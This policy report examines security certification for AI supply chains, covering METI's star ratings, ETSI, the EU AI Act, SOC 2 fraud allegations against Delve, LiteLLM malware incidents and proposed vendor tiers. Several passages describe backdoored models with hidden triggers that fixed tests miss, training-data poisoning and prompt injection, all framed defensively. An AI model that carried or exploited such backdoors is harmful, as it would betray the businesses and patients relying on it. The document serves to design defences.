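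Suppliers to makers of high-risk systems have a firmer obligation. The maker of such a system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Authorities can fine companies that break this rule. If the fine-tuning firm supplied a model for emergency patients, it could no longer ignore reasonable questions about its training data. The rule exempts free open-source components other than general-purpose models.

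### Management standards and national guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct mistakes. A certification body checks that the organisation has these and uses them. The standard includes controls on suppliers and on the quality and origin of data, but an organisation can omit a control if it justifies doing so.

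A certificate of this kind provides little evidence about any one model. Suppose the fine-tuning firm delivers forty models a year. An auditor might confirm that the firm has a procedure for recording data sources and read the records for three of the models, without testing any. If the booking assistant's model was not one of the three, nobody outside the firm has examined even its records. The certificate does make it more likely that the firm can answer the booking company's questions, because the firm has to keep records.

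In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed "overlays" that select controls from the catalogue and explain how to apply them in particular situations. These include developing AI, fine-tuning a predictive model, and running one or several AI agents. The overlays would bind a vendor only if a contract or another rule required them. CMMC's Level 2 requirements derive from the same catalogue, so the Pentagon could use the overlays for the framework that section 1513 requires.

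Japan's 2026 guidelines also address the vendor's product more directly than the country's star ratings do. One set covers security measures for AI, and its draft dealt mainly with attacks on language models in use, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The other covers the responsibilities of software suppliers, which in the draft included building security into their software, managing components from other suppliers and dealing quickly with vulnerabilities. Both sets could help fill the gap METI left by excluding products from its star ratings, but they are voluntary and give the booking company no rating to look up.

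| Instrument | What it covers | Who checks | Binding? | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | How organisations develop and run AI | Mostly the organisation itself | No | Published |
| UK code | The same | The organisation itself | No | Published, with an update planned to match ETSI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products | Mostly the manufacturer | Yes | Reporting in force, most duties from December 2027 |
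| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | The maker or an outside assessor | Yes | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Certification body | No | Certificates available |
| NIST overlays | AI systems and their development | Depends on who adopts them | Not by themselves | In development |
| Japan's two guidelines | AI security and software supply | Mostly the company itself | No | Issued in 2026 |

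### For and against testing the product

Testing a product lets the assessor examine what the buyer will use. A few hundred test conversations would probably reveal that a model mishandles cancellations, but a company rating would not. Many buyers can use the same test result, provided each receives the same file and checks its hash. Assessors should also test the settings and scripts delivered with the model, since Arif and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a harmful function in them.

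But models change often. If a laboratory needs three weeks to test a model and the vendor releases a new version every week, the result is three versions out of date when it arrives. Relying on an outdated result is more dangerous when a newer release is malicious. An accurate certificate for the version of LiteLLM before 1.107.0 could still have misled anyone who assumed it applied to 1.107.0.

ETSI (2026) accepts that one-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. For the booking assistant, a program could run the same test conversations every night and raise an alarm if the answers got worse. This would soon catch an update that broke cancellations. It would do little against a backdoor, because repeating a fixed set of tests that lacks the trigger will never activate it.

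A buyer who holds the weights can simply keep the tested version and test again before replacing it, but a buyer who uses a hosted model needs the provider's help to do this. ETSI recommends that developers let operators preview changes and choose between versions, but does not require it.

The other objection is that a model's behaviour depends on its use. ETSI's guide gives an example in which prompt injection is a high risk for a chatbot when it is used in recruitment but a low risk when it is used to summarise internal documents. A wrong answer from the booking model is a nuisance if a receptionist reads it first, but much worse if the model can change the calendar directly. A laboratory that tests only the weights can't know which use the buyer intends.

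The buyer therefore has to arrange some of the testing. ETSI requires operators to test a system before they deploy it, with support from the developer. The booking company may have nobody who knows how to do this, and would then have to pay an outside tester or rely on the fine-tuning firm, whose work it is trying to check.

### Risks that remain under both

If the fine-tuning firm held ★4 with its training machines in scope, followed ETSI's standard and sold the assistant under the Cyber Resilience Act, the booking company would be much better protected than with any one of these alone. The firm would guard its accounts, know what went into the model, test it and report serious incidents.

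ETSI requires developers to test their models, but a hidden trigger could still go undetected because no available test can find every backdoor. A dishonest vendor is even harder to catch because, under most of these rules, it tests its own product and writes its own records.

The firm would still have only a partial explanation of the base model. It has to assess the model's risks, but it cannot force a developer it has no contract with to reveal the training data. If the developer reveals nothing, the standard allows the firm to use the model with a written justification and safeguards.

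Private data could also leak through the model's answers. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers check whether users can reconstruct training data from a model's output. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect confidential data, but it does not prescribe this test.

If the booking company switched to a hosted model, it might also get little warning of changes. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but a notice with only the release date would not describe how the model's behavior will change.

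Nearly all of these rules might not apply to the data contractor. Its dataset is probably not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act's rule on written agreements would apply only if the assistant were high-risk. Under ETSI's standard, data custodians should check their data, but the contractor doesn't have to follow it. The fine-tuning firm would then be the only company obliged to look for poisoned conversations, and only because it had chosen to follow a voluntary standard.

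## How well do certificates predict security?

A certificate helps a buyer only if the companies that hold it are more secure than those that don't. This is probably true of Britain's Cyber Essentials, but researchers have found another certificate whose holders were worse than average. LiteLLM, the maker of the gateway library, had certificates both times attackers put malware into its releases in 2026. In March it advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two of the best-known security credentials, and by October it had a new SOC 2 report.

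### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attest

SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's controls, which are measures such as login rules and backups, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The report follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

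In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The scope can be narrow. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), for example, covers one computing platform at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as it stood on 1 August 2025.

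The company describes its own system and lists its controls, so it has a large say in what the auditor examines. The auditor must then design and run the tests and write the conclusions. If the fine-tuning firm listed a quarterly review of staff accounts as a control, the auditor would ask for records of the reviews but might have no reason to search the firm's public code for a forgotten key.

For ISO 27001, a certification body audits how a company manages its security risks. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It gives a buyer less information than a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which describes each test and its result, including failures. But companies usually show their SOC 2 reports only to customers who ask, so few outsiders can compare them.

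Even an honest audit could have missed the weaknesses behind the March attack. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said that a shared build environment, long-lived publishing credentials and a security scanner with no fixed version made the damage worse. SOC 2 has a criterion for managing suppliers, but an auditor could have confirmed that LiteLLM reviewed its suppliers every year without asking how its pipeline installed the scanner.

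### The accusations against Delve

Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM got its first certificates through Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing audits. Days before the March attack, a former Delve client writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of fraud in *Delve*. DeepDelver alleged that Delve gave its clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and had audit firms sign them without checking.

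DeepDelver's main evidence is a leaked spreadsheet linking to clients' reports, including 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software appears in 493 of those 494. That alone proves little, because companies can legitimately start from a template when they describe their systems.

The auditors' conclusions are harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test the same four controls, usually because the relevant event had not happened. For example, according to the reports, none of the 259 companies lost a customer during the period. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 700 billion. Even at 99% each, it would be about 7%. In every report, two of the four conclusions were missing the same word. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client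 had described its system.

Delve denies the allegations. It said on 20 March that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April. Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". The consultancy blog Development Corporate reports that one of the audit firms has denied any affiliation with Delve.

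DeepDelver is anonymous, had fallen out with Delve and admits that their own company knowingly gave customers false answers. But anyone with the files can repeat the comparison of the reports, so it does not depend on DeepDelver's honesty. Delve had told clients that a document with links to draft reports had become public by mistake. DeepDelver replies that the finished reports differed from the drafts only in the auditor's signature. The files are strong evidence that somebody wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, but they are weaker evidence about what Delve's managers intended and do not establish that LiteLLM's own reports were false.

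According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never looked at the company's worthless SOC 2 report and only wanted to know that it existed. Other customers needed only a couple of follow-up questions to expose it. They asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it could not honestly supply them.

### A new report before the second attack

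After the March attack, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 with Vanta, a different compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. The dates below come from LiteLLM's announcements and its account of the October attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Attackers publish two malicious releases |
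| 30 March | LiteLLM announces the recertification |
| 27 May | Somebody puts a master key in a public repository |
| 8 September | LiteLLM announces its new SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the master key |
| 21 October | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes a third malicious release |

LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* mentions "an independent auditor" but does not name it, so a customer has to request the report to find out who signed it. The announcement also describes the recertification as complete, although the March plan included ISO 27001 and LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* page listed only SOC 2 in November.

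The exposed key had been valid for more than three months when LiteLLM announced the report. Unless the period the auditor examined ended before June, anyone who found the key could have used it during at least part of that period. There are innocent explanations for why LiteLLM still passed. The key opened an experimental platform that may have been outside the audit's scope, and the auditor may have seen only a list on which LiteLLM had marked the key for cancellation. LiteLLM relaxed its rule on approving releases about six weeks after the announcement, so the auditor could not have reported that change.

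The October attack shows that a company can have a recent SOC 2 report, with no known connection to Delve, and still leave a key exposed for months. It doesn't show that such reports are worthless, because judging that requires comparing companies that have one with companies that don't. Suppose attackers broke into 2% of companies with a report each year and 6% of those without. The report would be a very useful sign of security, yet 200 of every 10,000 companies that had one would still be broken into each year, and any of those break-ins could be reported in the same way as the October attack.

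### Fewer insurance claims in Britain

The best-known comparison concerns the British Cyber Essentials scheme. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. At that rate, if 50 in every 1,000 insured firms without it claimed in a year, 4 in every 1,000 with it would.

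The UK government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, instead reports 92% fewer insurance claims by organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", which could include firms without a certificate. Claims are also an imperfect measure of break-ins. Small British firms that certify their whole organisation can get basic cyber insurance with the certificate, and a firm that never sought a policy may forget that it can claim on it.

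A bigger problem is that careful firms choose to certify. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, about 0.6%. Such a small group is unlikely to be typical. These firms may have had good backups and a competent IT manager before they applied, in which case the certificate did not cause their low number of claims.

Self-selection probably does not explain the whole difference in claims. If the certificate made no difference, the firms that chose it would have claimed only about a twelfth as often as others even without it. Careful firms could hardly claim so much less often unless the things they do, such as installing updates and closing old accounts, prevent break-ins, and Cyber Essentials largely requires those same things.

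A government needs to know whether the certificate makes firms safer, but a buyer such as the booking company has good reason to prefer certified suppliers even if they were already safe before certification. Once large customers require the certificate, careless firms apply for it too, and it then predicts security only to the extent that its requirements improve the firms that meet them.

Clark also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through suppliers. This is better evidence in one respect, because some of those suppliers got the certificate only because they had to. However, a company that imposes this rule probably takes other precautions too, such as dropping its worst suppliers.

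Surveys do not settle how well certificates predict security. For a UK government evaluation published on the day of the speech, researchers collected 606 survey responses from current and former certificate holders, interviewed 33 of them, studied three certified organisations in detail and ran a comparison survey. Clark cited its finding that 82% of certified organisations were confident in the protection, but firms that have paid for a certificate have a reason to view it favourably.

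The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, whose fifth wave took place in summer 2025, examines how organisations' security measures relate to the incidents they suffer. Any survey of incidents is biased against careful firms, because a firm that keeps good logs notices break-ins that a careless firm never discovers.

A more reliable study would match the list of certified organisations with a list of those that reported incidents, and account for their size and industry. The British government cannot yet do this. It knows which organisations hold the certificate but has no data on whether they reported an incident in the past year, according to *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Narayan (2025).

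### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Certification can also attract the firms that deserve it least. Benjamin Edelman studied this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006. TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show that they followed its privacy rules. Edelman checked a long list of popular websites against results from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded software from each site and signed up with new email addresses to see which sites passed on spyware or spam.

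SiteAdvisor's tests found that 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. The seal was therefore a reason to be slightly more suspicious of a site. Sites with a privacy seal from BBBOnLine, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, where an offer appeals most to the people it is least meant to attract. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an obscure site that sends spam gains a lot, and TRUSTe's rules were easy enough for such a site to meet. TRUSTe also had little reason to expel sites that paid its fees. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual checks it promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

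TRUSTe never promised to test for spyware. A site's privacy policy could openly allow it to sell addresses to spammers, and the seal would still be accurate. But visitors took the seal as a sign that the site was safe. A customer who treats a SOC 2 logo as an assessment of the software makes much the same mistake.

Unlike TRUSTe's rules, which did little to improve bad websites, the requirements of Cyber Essentials are themselves protections. A firm that installs updates within 14 days is safer even if it does so only to get the certificate.

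### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where state rules required some polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state regulator and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

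They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new arrangement for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent staff to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

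Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, apparently because they could no longer count on a false report.

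Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the insurance figures, because careful plants could not opt into the new arrangement. But the changes were all made together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Independent pay might have done little without the repeat measurements.

Security is also harder to measure than chimney smoke. A second inspector can measure the same chimney again and compare the readings, but two competent security assessors may honestly disagree about whether a firm's incident plan is good enough. This gives an assessor who wants to please a client more room to do so without telling an outright lie. The conflict of interest could therefore be worse in security than in Gujarat, though nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on security assessors.

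### Four conditions for an informative certificate

A certificate carries information if careful firms are more likely to hold it than careless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much it should change a buyer's opinion:

odds after = odds before × (share of careful firms that hold it / share of careless firms that hold it).

Suppose half of all fine-tuning firms are careful. If 60% of careful firms and 15% of careless ones hold a certificate, 80% of holders are careful. If 60% of both groups hold it, the buyer learns nothing from it. If careless firms are more likely to hold it, as with TRUSTe, a certified firm is more likely to be careless than an uncertified one.

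For a certificate to predict security, careful firms must find it easier to obtain than careless firms do. Michael Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973): employers can use a degree to identify able workers, even if it teaches nothing, provided that able students find it easier to earn. A high fee alone does not create this difference, and it keeps out small firms whether or not they are careful. The difficulty for a careless firm should come from the work of fixing its security.

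A careless firm can avoid that work by cheating. Let V be the extra profit it expects from the certificate and f the cost of a false application. Let d be the chance that somebody catches it, and P what it then loses, including contracts and fines. Cheating pays if

V − f > d × P.

The cost f can be low. DeepDelver's company received an opening offer of $15,000 for SOC 2, and the price dropped to $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. If V is $100,000 and f is $10,000, a scheme that catches 5% of cheats would need a penalty of more than $1.8 million to deter them. If it caught half, $180,000 would be enough. A small firm could go bankrupt instead of paying $1.8 million, so harsh penalties cannot make up for infrequent checks.

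The other three conditions follow from this. Independent assessors raise d because they gain nothing by overlooking a false answer. Spot checks raise it further and also catch assessors who are formally independent but not in practice. Punishment sets P, and without it a firm caught cheating is no worse off than one that never applied.

### How Japan's ★3 and ★4 compare

METI's stars have not been tried in practice, but their published procedures can be compared with the four conditions.

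| Condition | ★3 | ★4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for careful firms | Partly, because a false answer costs almost nothing | Mostly, because a careless firm has to get through a visit and a scan |
| Independent assessor | No, the expert may be an employee | Partly, the company pays an approved outside body |
| Spot checks | None in the basic rules | None in the basic rules |
| Punishment | IPA can withdraw the star | IPA can withdraw the star and bar the firm for a year |

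The expert who signs a firm's ★3 answers has a professional reputation to lose, but if the expert is an employee, refusing to sign could cause conflict with their boss. Losing the star is also a mild punishment for a firm that expects a large contract. ★3 therefore probably works well for honest firms that want to find their own gaps, but much less well as evidence about a firm the buyer has reason to doubt.

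★4 is stronger evidence. Its network scan is the part most like the smoke measurements in Gujarat, because another tester could repeat it and compare the results. The rest of the assessment depends more on the assessor's judgement, and the client pays the assessor, as clients paid Gujarat's auditors under the old system. IPA's power to withdraw an assessor's approval matters more than its power over any single company, because an assessor that loses its approval loses all its ★4 clients at once.

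Random checks would be particularly effective against dishonest assessors and experts. If IPA checked one star in twenty, a firm with a false answer would have a 5% chance of exposure. An expert who had signed false answers for 40 firms would have about an 87% chance that IPA checked at least one of them. IPA could also search for copied text if it collected the completed spreadsheets. Anyone who compares a few reports in the Delve files can see the repeated conclusions, but each customer normally sees only one report.

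The first results may make the stars look better than they are. Most firms are waiting, so the early applicants will probably be well-run companies that find the requirements easy, as the 0.6% in Britain may have been. A low rate of break-ins among them would be poor evidence about the security of suppliers that apply later because a customer insists.

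## How could tiers be designed for AI component vendors?

A tiered scheme for AI component vendors has to specify which tier each vendor should reach and what each tier requires. METI mixed the two when it defined ★3 by the attackers' methods and ★4 by the damage an attack would do. It is better to assign vendors to tiers by the damage an attack could do, then set each tier's requirements by the attackers its vendors should withstand.

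### Damage, access and replaceability

METI's draft policy of December 2025 gives an example of how a buyer might choose a supplier's tier. The supplier needs ★4 if an interruption at the supplier would unacceptably delay the buyer's important work, or if an attack on the supplier would seriously threaten the buyer's confidential information. Otherwise, it needs ★3. The buyer can ask for more if the supplier or similar firms have had recent incidents, or if the supplier depends on a subcontractor that matters to the buyer.

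Under these questions, the developer of the booking assistant's base model would get only ★3, because it neither holds the booking company's data nor keeps the assistant running. Yet a backdoor in its model could cancel appointments. A scheme for AI should therefore also assess the worst the component could do with the permissions the buyer gives it.

Each buyer also sees only its own share of the damage. Suppose a serious break-in at the fine-tuning firm would cost each of its forty customers $20,000. A stricter assessment would cost $30,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a break-in by five percentage points. One customer would gain $1,000 a year from the assessment, far too little to justify buying it alone. All forty together would gain $40,000 a year, which is $10,000 more than the assessment costs.

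Buyers may make the opposite mistake, demanding too high a tier, when the vendor pays. One respondent to METI's consultation warned that cautious buyers would demand ★4 from suppliers for whom ★3 was enough, and asked for guidelines to restrain them. METI said it would consider this. A scheme could reduce both errors by setting a default tier for each kind of vendor, based partly on how many customers the vendor has, and letting buyers depart from the default if they give a reason.

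Access to the buyer's systems is easier to judge than damage, because the buyer can list the accounts and connections it has given each supplier. But the contractor that labelled the conversations has no account at the booking company, yet its data affects every answer the assistant gives. Access works best as a criterion for agent tools, because their permissions largely determine how much harm they can do.

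How easily a component can be replaced matters for continuity but hardly at all for theft. A company could replace a gateway library like LiteLLM fairly easily, but within hours of October's malicious release the attacker was trying stolen logins. Some AI components are also harder to replace than they look. If the booking company wanted a different base model, the fine-tuning firm would have to repeat its training and tests. Another respondent told METI that the measure of replaceability in METI's example was too simple, and proposed adding how far the buyer depends on the supplier's programming interfaces and how quickly the buyer must recover. METI replied that buyers were free to set their own measures.

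### RAND's five levels for model weights

The best-known tiers based on attackers come from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which studied how the developers of the most capable models could prevent the theft of their weights. Its researchers listed 38 methods of attack and consulted experts on how feasible each was, on a scale from 1 to 5, for five categories of attacker. They generally placed a defence against a method in the lowest tier whose attackers scored above 1 for that method.

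| Level | Attackers | Example of a supply chain measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of outside software before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of software, and make supply chain security match the organisation's own |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Use only software that meets SLSA level 3 |
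| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Take software and hardware only from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources |

Buyers can use levels like these to see which threats a supplier is protected against, which a count of requirements would not show. For example, a supplier at SL2 has no particular protection against its own employees, because the levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own needs. This suits a company that bears its own losses, but companies can then differ widely on what is secure enough, which is a problem when their failures harm other people.

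However, as RAND notes, the levels do not determine which one a vendor needs. A small firm may have weights that no foreign government wants. Someone still has to judge the value of the component and the damage its loss would do.

RAND also did not intend the levels as a compliance regime, and it considered only theft, not poisoned training data or attacks on a model's integrity. This leaves a large gap for open-weight models. Guarding copies of weights that anyone can download is pointless, so the booking assistant's base model would not need a security level. But an intruder who altered it before release could affect everyone who builds on it.

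*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), partly fills this gap by extending the top level to cover tampering and availability as well as theft. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and its measures include a network with no outside connections. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the same five-level approach to the know-how behind AI systems and introduces supply chain assurance at the third level.

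The upper levels are too demanding for most vendors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no company met SL3, though that may have changed. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

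Three tiers for ordinary AI vendors could therefore follow the first three levels, but cover tampering as well as theft. Tier 1 would protect against amateurs and untargeted attacks, tier 2 against professional criminals who make a moderate effort, and tier 3 against criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. The few developers whose models interest foreign intelligence services need stricter requirements, which don't belong in a scheme meant for thousands of companies.

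### An added module or a separate scheme

A government could add an AI module to an existing company rating, as Singapore has done, or set up a separate scheme. The strongest reason for a module is that ordinary security failures appear to explain all six of the supplier attacks compared earlier. A separate AI scheme would either leave out passwords and access keys, and miss the most likely route of attack, or include them, and make vendors pay two assessors to check the same things.

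A separate scheme could hire its own specialists and revise its rules faster. METI's draft had 157 criteria for ★4, agreed across many industries, and the ministry will not want to revise that list whenever researchers find a new way to poison a dataset. A separate scheme could also assess products, which METI's star ratings do not cover.

A module can have most of these advantages if it has its own experts and revision timetable. It should also be compulsory for any rated company that sells AI components. If vendors can leave it out, those with the worst training practices have the most reason to do so, and customers may not notice that the certificate omits it. The public register should therefore show the AI result separately, with the product lines it covers.

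A respondent proposed to METI a "★3.5" tier, in which an outside body would examine a company's evidence without a site visit or technical test. METI promised only to consider it. This approach would suit a module well, because a specialist could review AI training records remotely while an ordinary assessor visited the office.

### Requirements for four kinds of vendor

The table below illustrates what such a module could contain. Each tier includes the ones below it, and every vendor would also need a general company rating. A source in the last column means the requirement comes from a published control, while "synthesis" means the author proposed it. The author also proposed the evidence and tier in every row.

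| Vendor | Tier | Requirement | Evidence for the assessor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 1 | Publish a hash of every released model file | The assessor downloads a file and recalculates its hash | ETSI |
| Model developer | 2 | Sign each checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) and verify it before the next stage of training | Signing records for a release the assessor picks | Coalition for Secure AI |
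| Model developer | 3 | Pay outsiders to try to alter the weights unnoticed | Their report and the repairs that followed | Synthesis |
| Data supplier | 1 | Keep a manifest of sources, versions and processing steps | The assessor traces some examples back to their source | Coalition for Secure AI |
| Data supplier | 2 | Record who labelled each example, and have a second person relabel a random sample | Labelling records and rates of disagreement | Synthesis |
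| Data supplier | 3 | Isolate incoming data until a program has screened it and a person has reviewed it | Logs, and the result for harmless test examples the assessor planted | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Software or agent-tool supplier | 1 | Fix the versions of dependencies, check their hashes, and limit each tool's permissions | Build settings, and a reason for each permission | Coalition for Secure AI and ETSI |
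| Software or agent-tool supplier | 2 | Follow NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Review and test records for a release the assessor picks | RAND |
| Software or agent-tool supplier | 3 | Build at SLSA level 3, and record every source repository used | The build record, compared with the genuine repositories | RAND for SLSA, synthesis for the repositories |
| Hosted model service | 1 | Replace access keys regularly, and cancel exposed ones within a day | Key records, and a test that cancelled keys no longer work | Coalition for Secure AI for replacement, synthesis for the deadline |
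| Hosted model service | 2 | Announce model changes, and keep the old version available for 30 days | Dated notices, and a request sent to the old version | ETSI for the notice, synthesis for the 30 days |
| Hosted model service | 3 | Give customers hardware-signed proof of which model version is running | A comparison of the proof with the model's hash | Synthesis |

Several rows let the assessor choose what to examine, because a vendor that picks its own example will show its tidiest release. If the vendor doesn't know which release the assessor will choose, it has to keep all its records in order. The test of cancelled keys follows the same reasoning. An assessor who only read LiteLLM's list of keys to cancel might have been satisfied, but trying the master key would have shown that it still worked.

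Software suppliers may soon have much of this evidence ready. METI is drafting guidance on applying the NIST framework in Japan, according to デジタル・ガバナンス／サイバーセキュリティニュース's *経済産業省「SSDF 導入ガイダンス案」が目指すもの* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The guidance is meant to help suppliers explain to customers, with evidence, what organisation, development environment and checks produced their software, instead of just saying it is safe.

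Relabelling a sample works better on a small dataset than on the huge collections used to train base models. If 250 of the contractor's 5,000 conversations were poisoned, a second person who relabelled 100 at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of them. That person would notice a plainly wrong label, but would not recognise a poisoned conversation that looked as innocent as the number lists in *Homeopathic Learning*.

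The strictest requirement for data suppliers has the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues require screening for harmful content, but they say that detecting it reliably is an open research problem and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A tier 3 rating would show that a supplier screens its data but would not prove that the data is clean.

### Tiers for the booking company's suppliers

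The fine-tuning firm needs tier 2. It holds conversations that may come from real patients, and it controls the weights that determine what the assistant does. A fault could cancel appointments, but staff would soon notice and could call the patients. If the firm supplied a model used to decide which emergency patient to treat first, it would need tier 3, because a patient might die before anybody noticed a fault.

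The data contractor also needs tier 2, both to protect patient confidentiality and to guard against data poisoning. Using invented conversations would remove the confidentiality concern but not the risk of poisoning, and the fine-tuning firm cannot reliably find poisoned examples after delivery. The contractor is probably the smallest company in the chain, so tier 2 will burden it more than any other company.

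The right tier for the calendar tool's supplier depends on how the booking company runs the tool and what it lets the tool change. If the tool can change every appointment and runs on the same server as the company's access keys, the supplier needs tier 2. If the company runs the tool in isolation and lets it change only the logged-in patient's appointments, tier 1 is enough. Limiting a tool's permissions may take an engineer a few days, which is probably cheaper than paying for a stricter certificate every year. It also protects against faults that no assessor would find.

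The base model's developer should be held to tier 3, because a backdoor in its model could reach everyone who builds on it. The booking company alone would not justify this tier, and it has no contract through which to demand that the developer meet it. Pressure on the developer would have to come from large customers, governments or the scheme's default tiers.

The cloud host still needs ★4 for continuity, but it does not need the AI module as long as it only rents out machines. If the booking company switched to a model that the host supplied and ran, the host would become a hosted model service and need tier 2, mainly so that it could not replace the model without warning. The gateway library is open source, and the booking company has no contract with its developers either.

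### Keeping a rating current

A three-year certificate would cover 156 versions of a model that its developer updates weekly. The underlying software changes quickly too. Clubic reported in November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month. A vendor has to find out quickly which of these flaws affect it.

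The most familiar approach is to reassess a vendor after a major change. METI's draft gives examples of changes that would require a new ★4 assessment, such as replacing many computers, moving a large part of the company's IT to the cloud or greatly altering its network. None of them involves a new model. An AI module could also require reassessment after the vendor adopts a new base model, adds a new supplier of training data, widens an agent tool's permissions or changes who can approve a release. A routine update from the same data and pipeline should not count, or the vendor could need reassessment every week.

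This method is slow, and it depends on the vendor to report the change. LiteLLM relaxed its rule on approving releases only days before the October attack, and no assessor could have arranged a visit in that time. A company might still reconsider such a change if it had to explain it to an assessor. For most changes, a short written notice would be enough, and the assessor could then ask questions or visit.

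Continuous monitoring is faster but covers less. Every night, a program could search public code for a vendor's keys, test whether any still worked, and scan the vendor's internet-facing machines for flaws that attackers are using. If the scheme had run such a program, rather than leaving it to the vendor, it would very likely have raised an alarm about LiteLLM's master key in May. The scheme would need the vendor's permission to test keys, and would become a target for thieves if it stored what it found.

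The vendor can also monitor the model's software from inside. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording which functions the software calls during training and testing, then watching for unusual calls in live use. This would immediately reveal an attempt by the booking assistant to read files on the server, but it would miss a backdoor that cancelled appointments through the calendar tool, because the assistant makes the same call every day for patients who want to cancel.

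Requiring vendors to report incidents costs them little until an incident occurs. The reports come too late for the first victims but give other customers time to replace stolen keys. In January 2026 the Japan Foreign Trade Council, a trade association, asked METI to set out what a rated company must report after a break-in, when an assessor should review the rating and when the company should lose it. Withdrawing the rating automatically would be a mistake, because it would give companies a reason to conceal incidents. It would be better to suspend a rating only if the company concealed the incident, had failed to meet a requirement, or did not fix the fault in time.

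Vendors at every tier should report incidents, since an email is enough and even a small vendor can send one. Notices of major changes could start at tier 2 and continuous monitoring at tier 3, although the nightly search for exposed keys is cheap enough to offer at every tier. The AI module should expire after a year, even if the general rating lasts three. One respondent complained to METI that ★3 companies need an expert's confirmation every year while ★4 companies see an assessor only every third year, and proposed extending ★3 to three years. For AI, it makes more sense to shorten the interval between assessments for the stricter tier.

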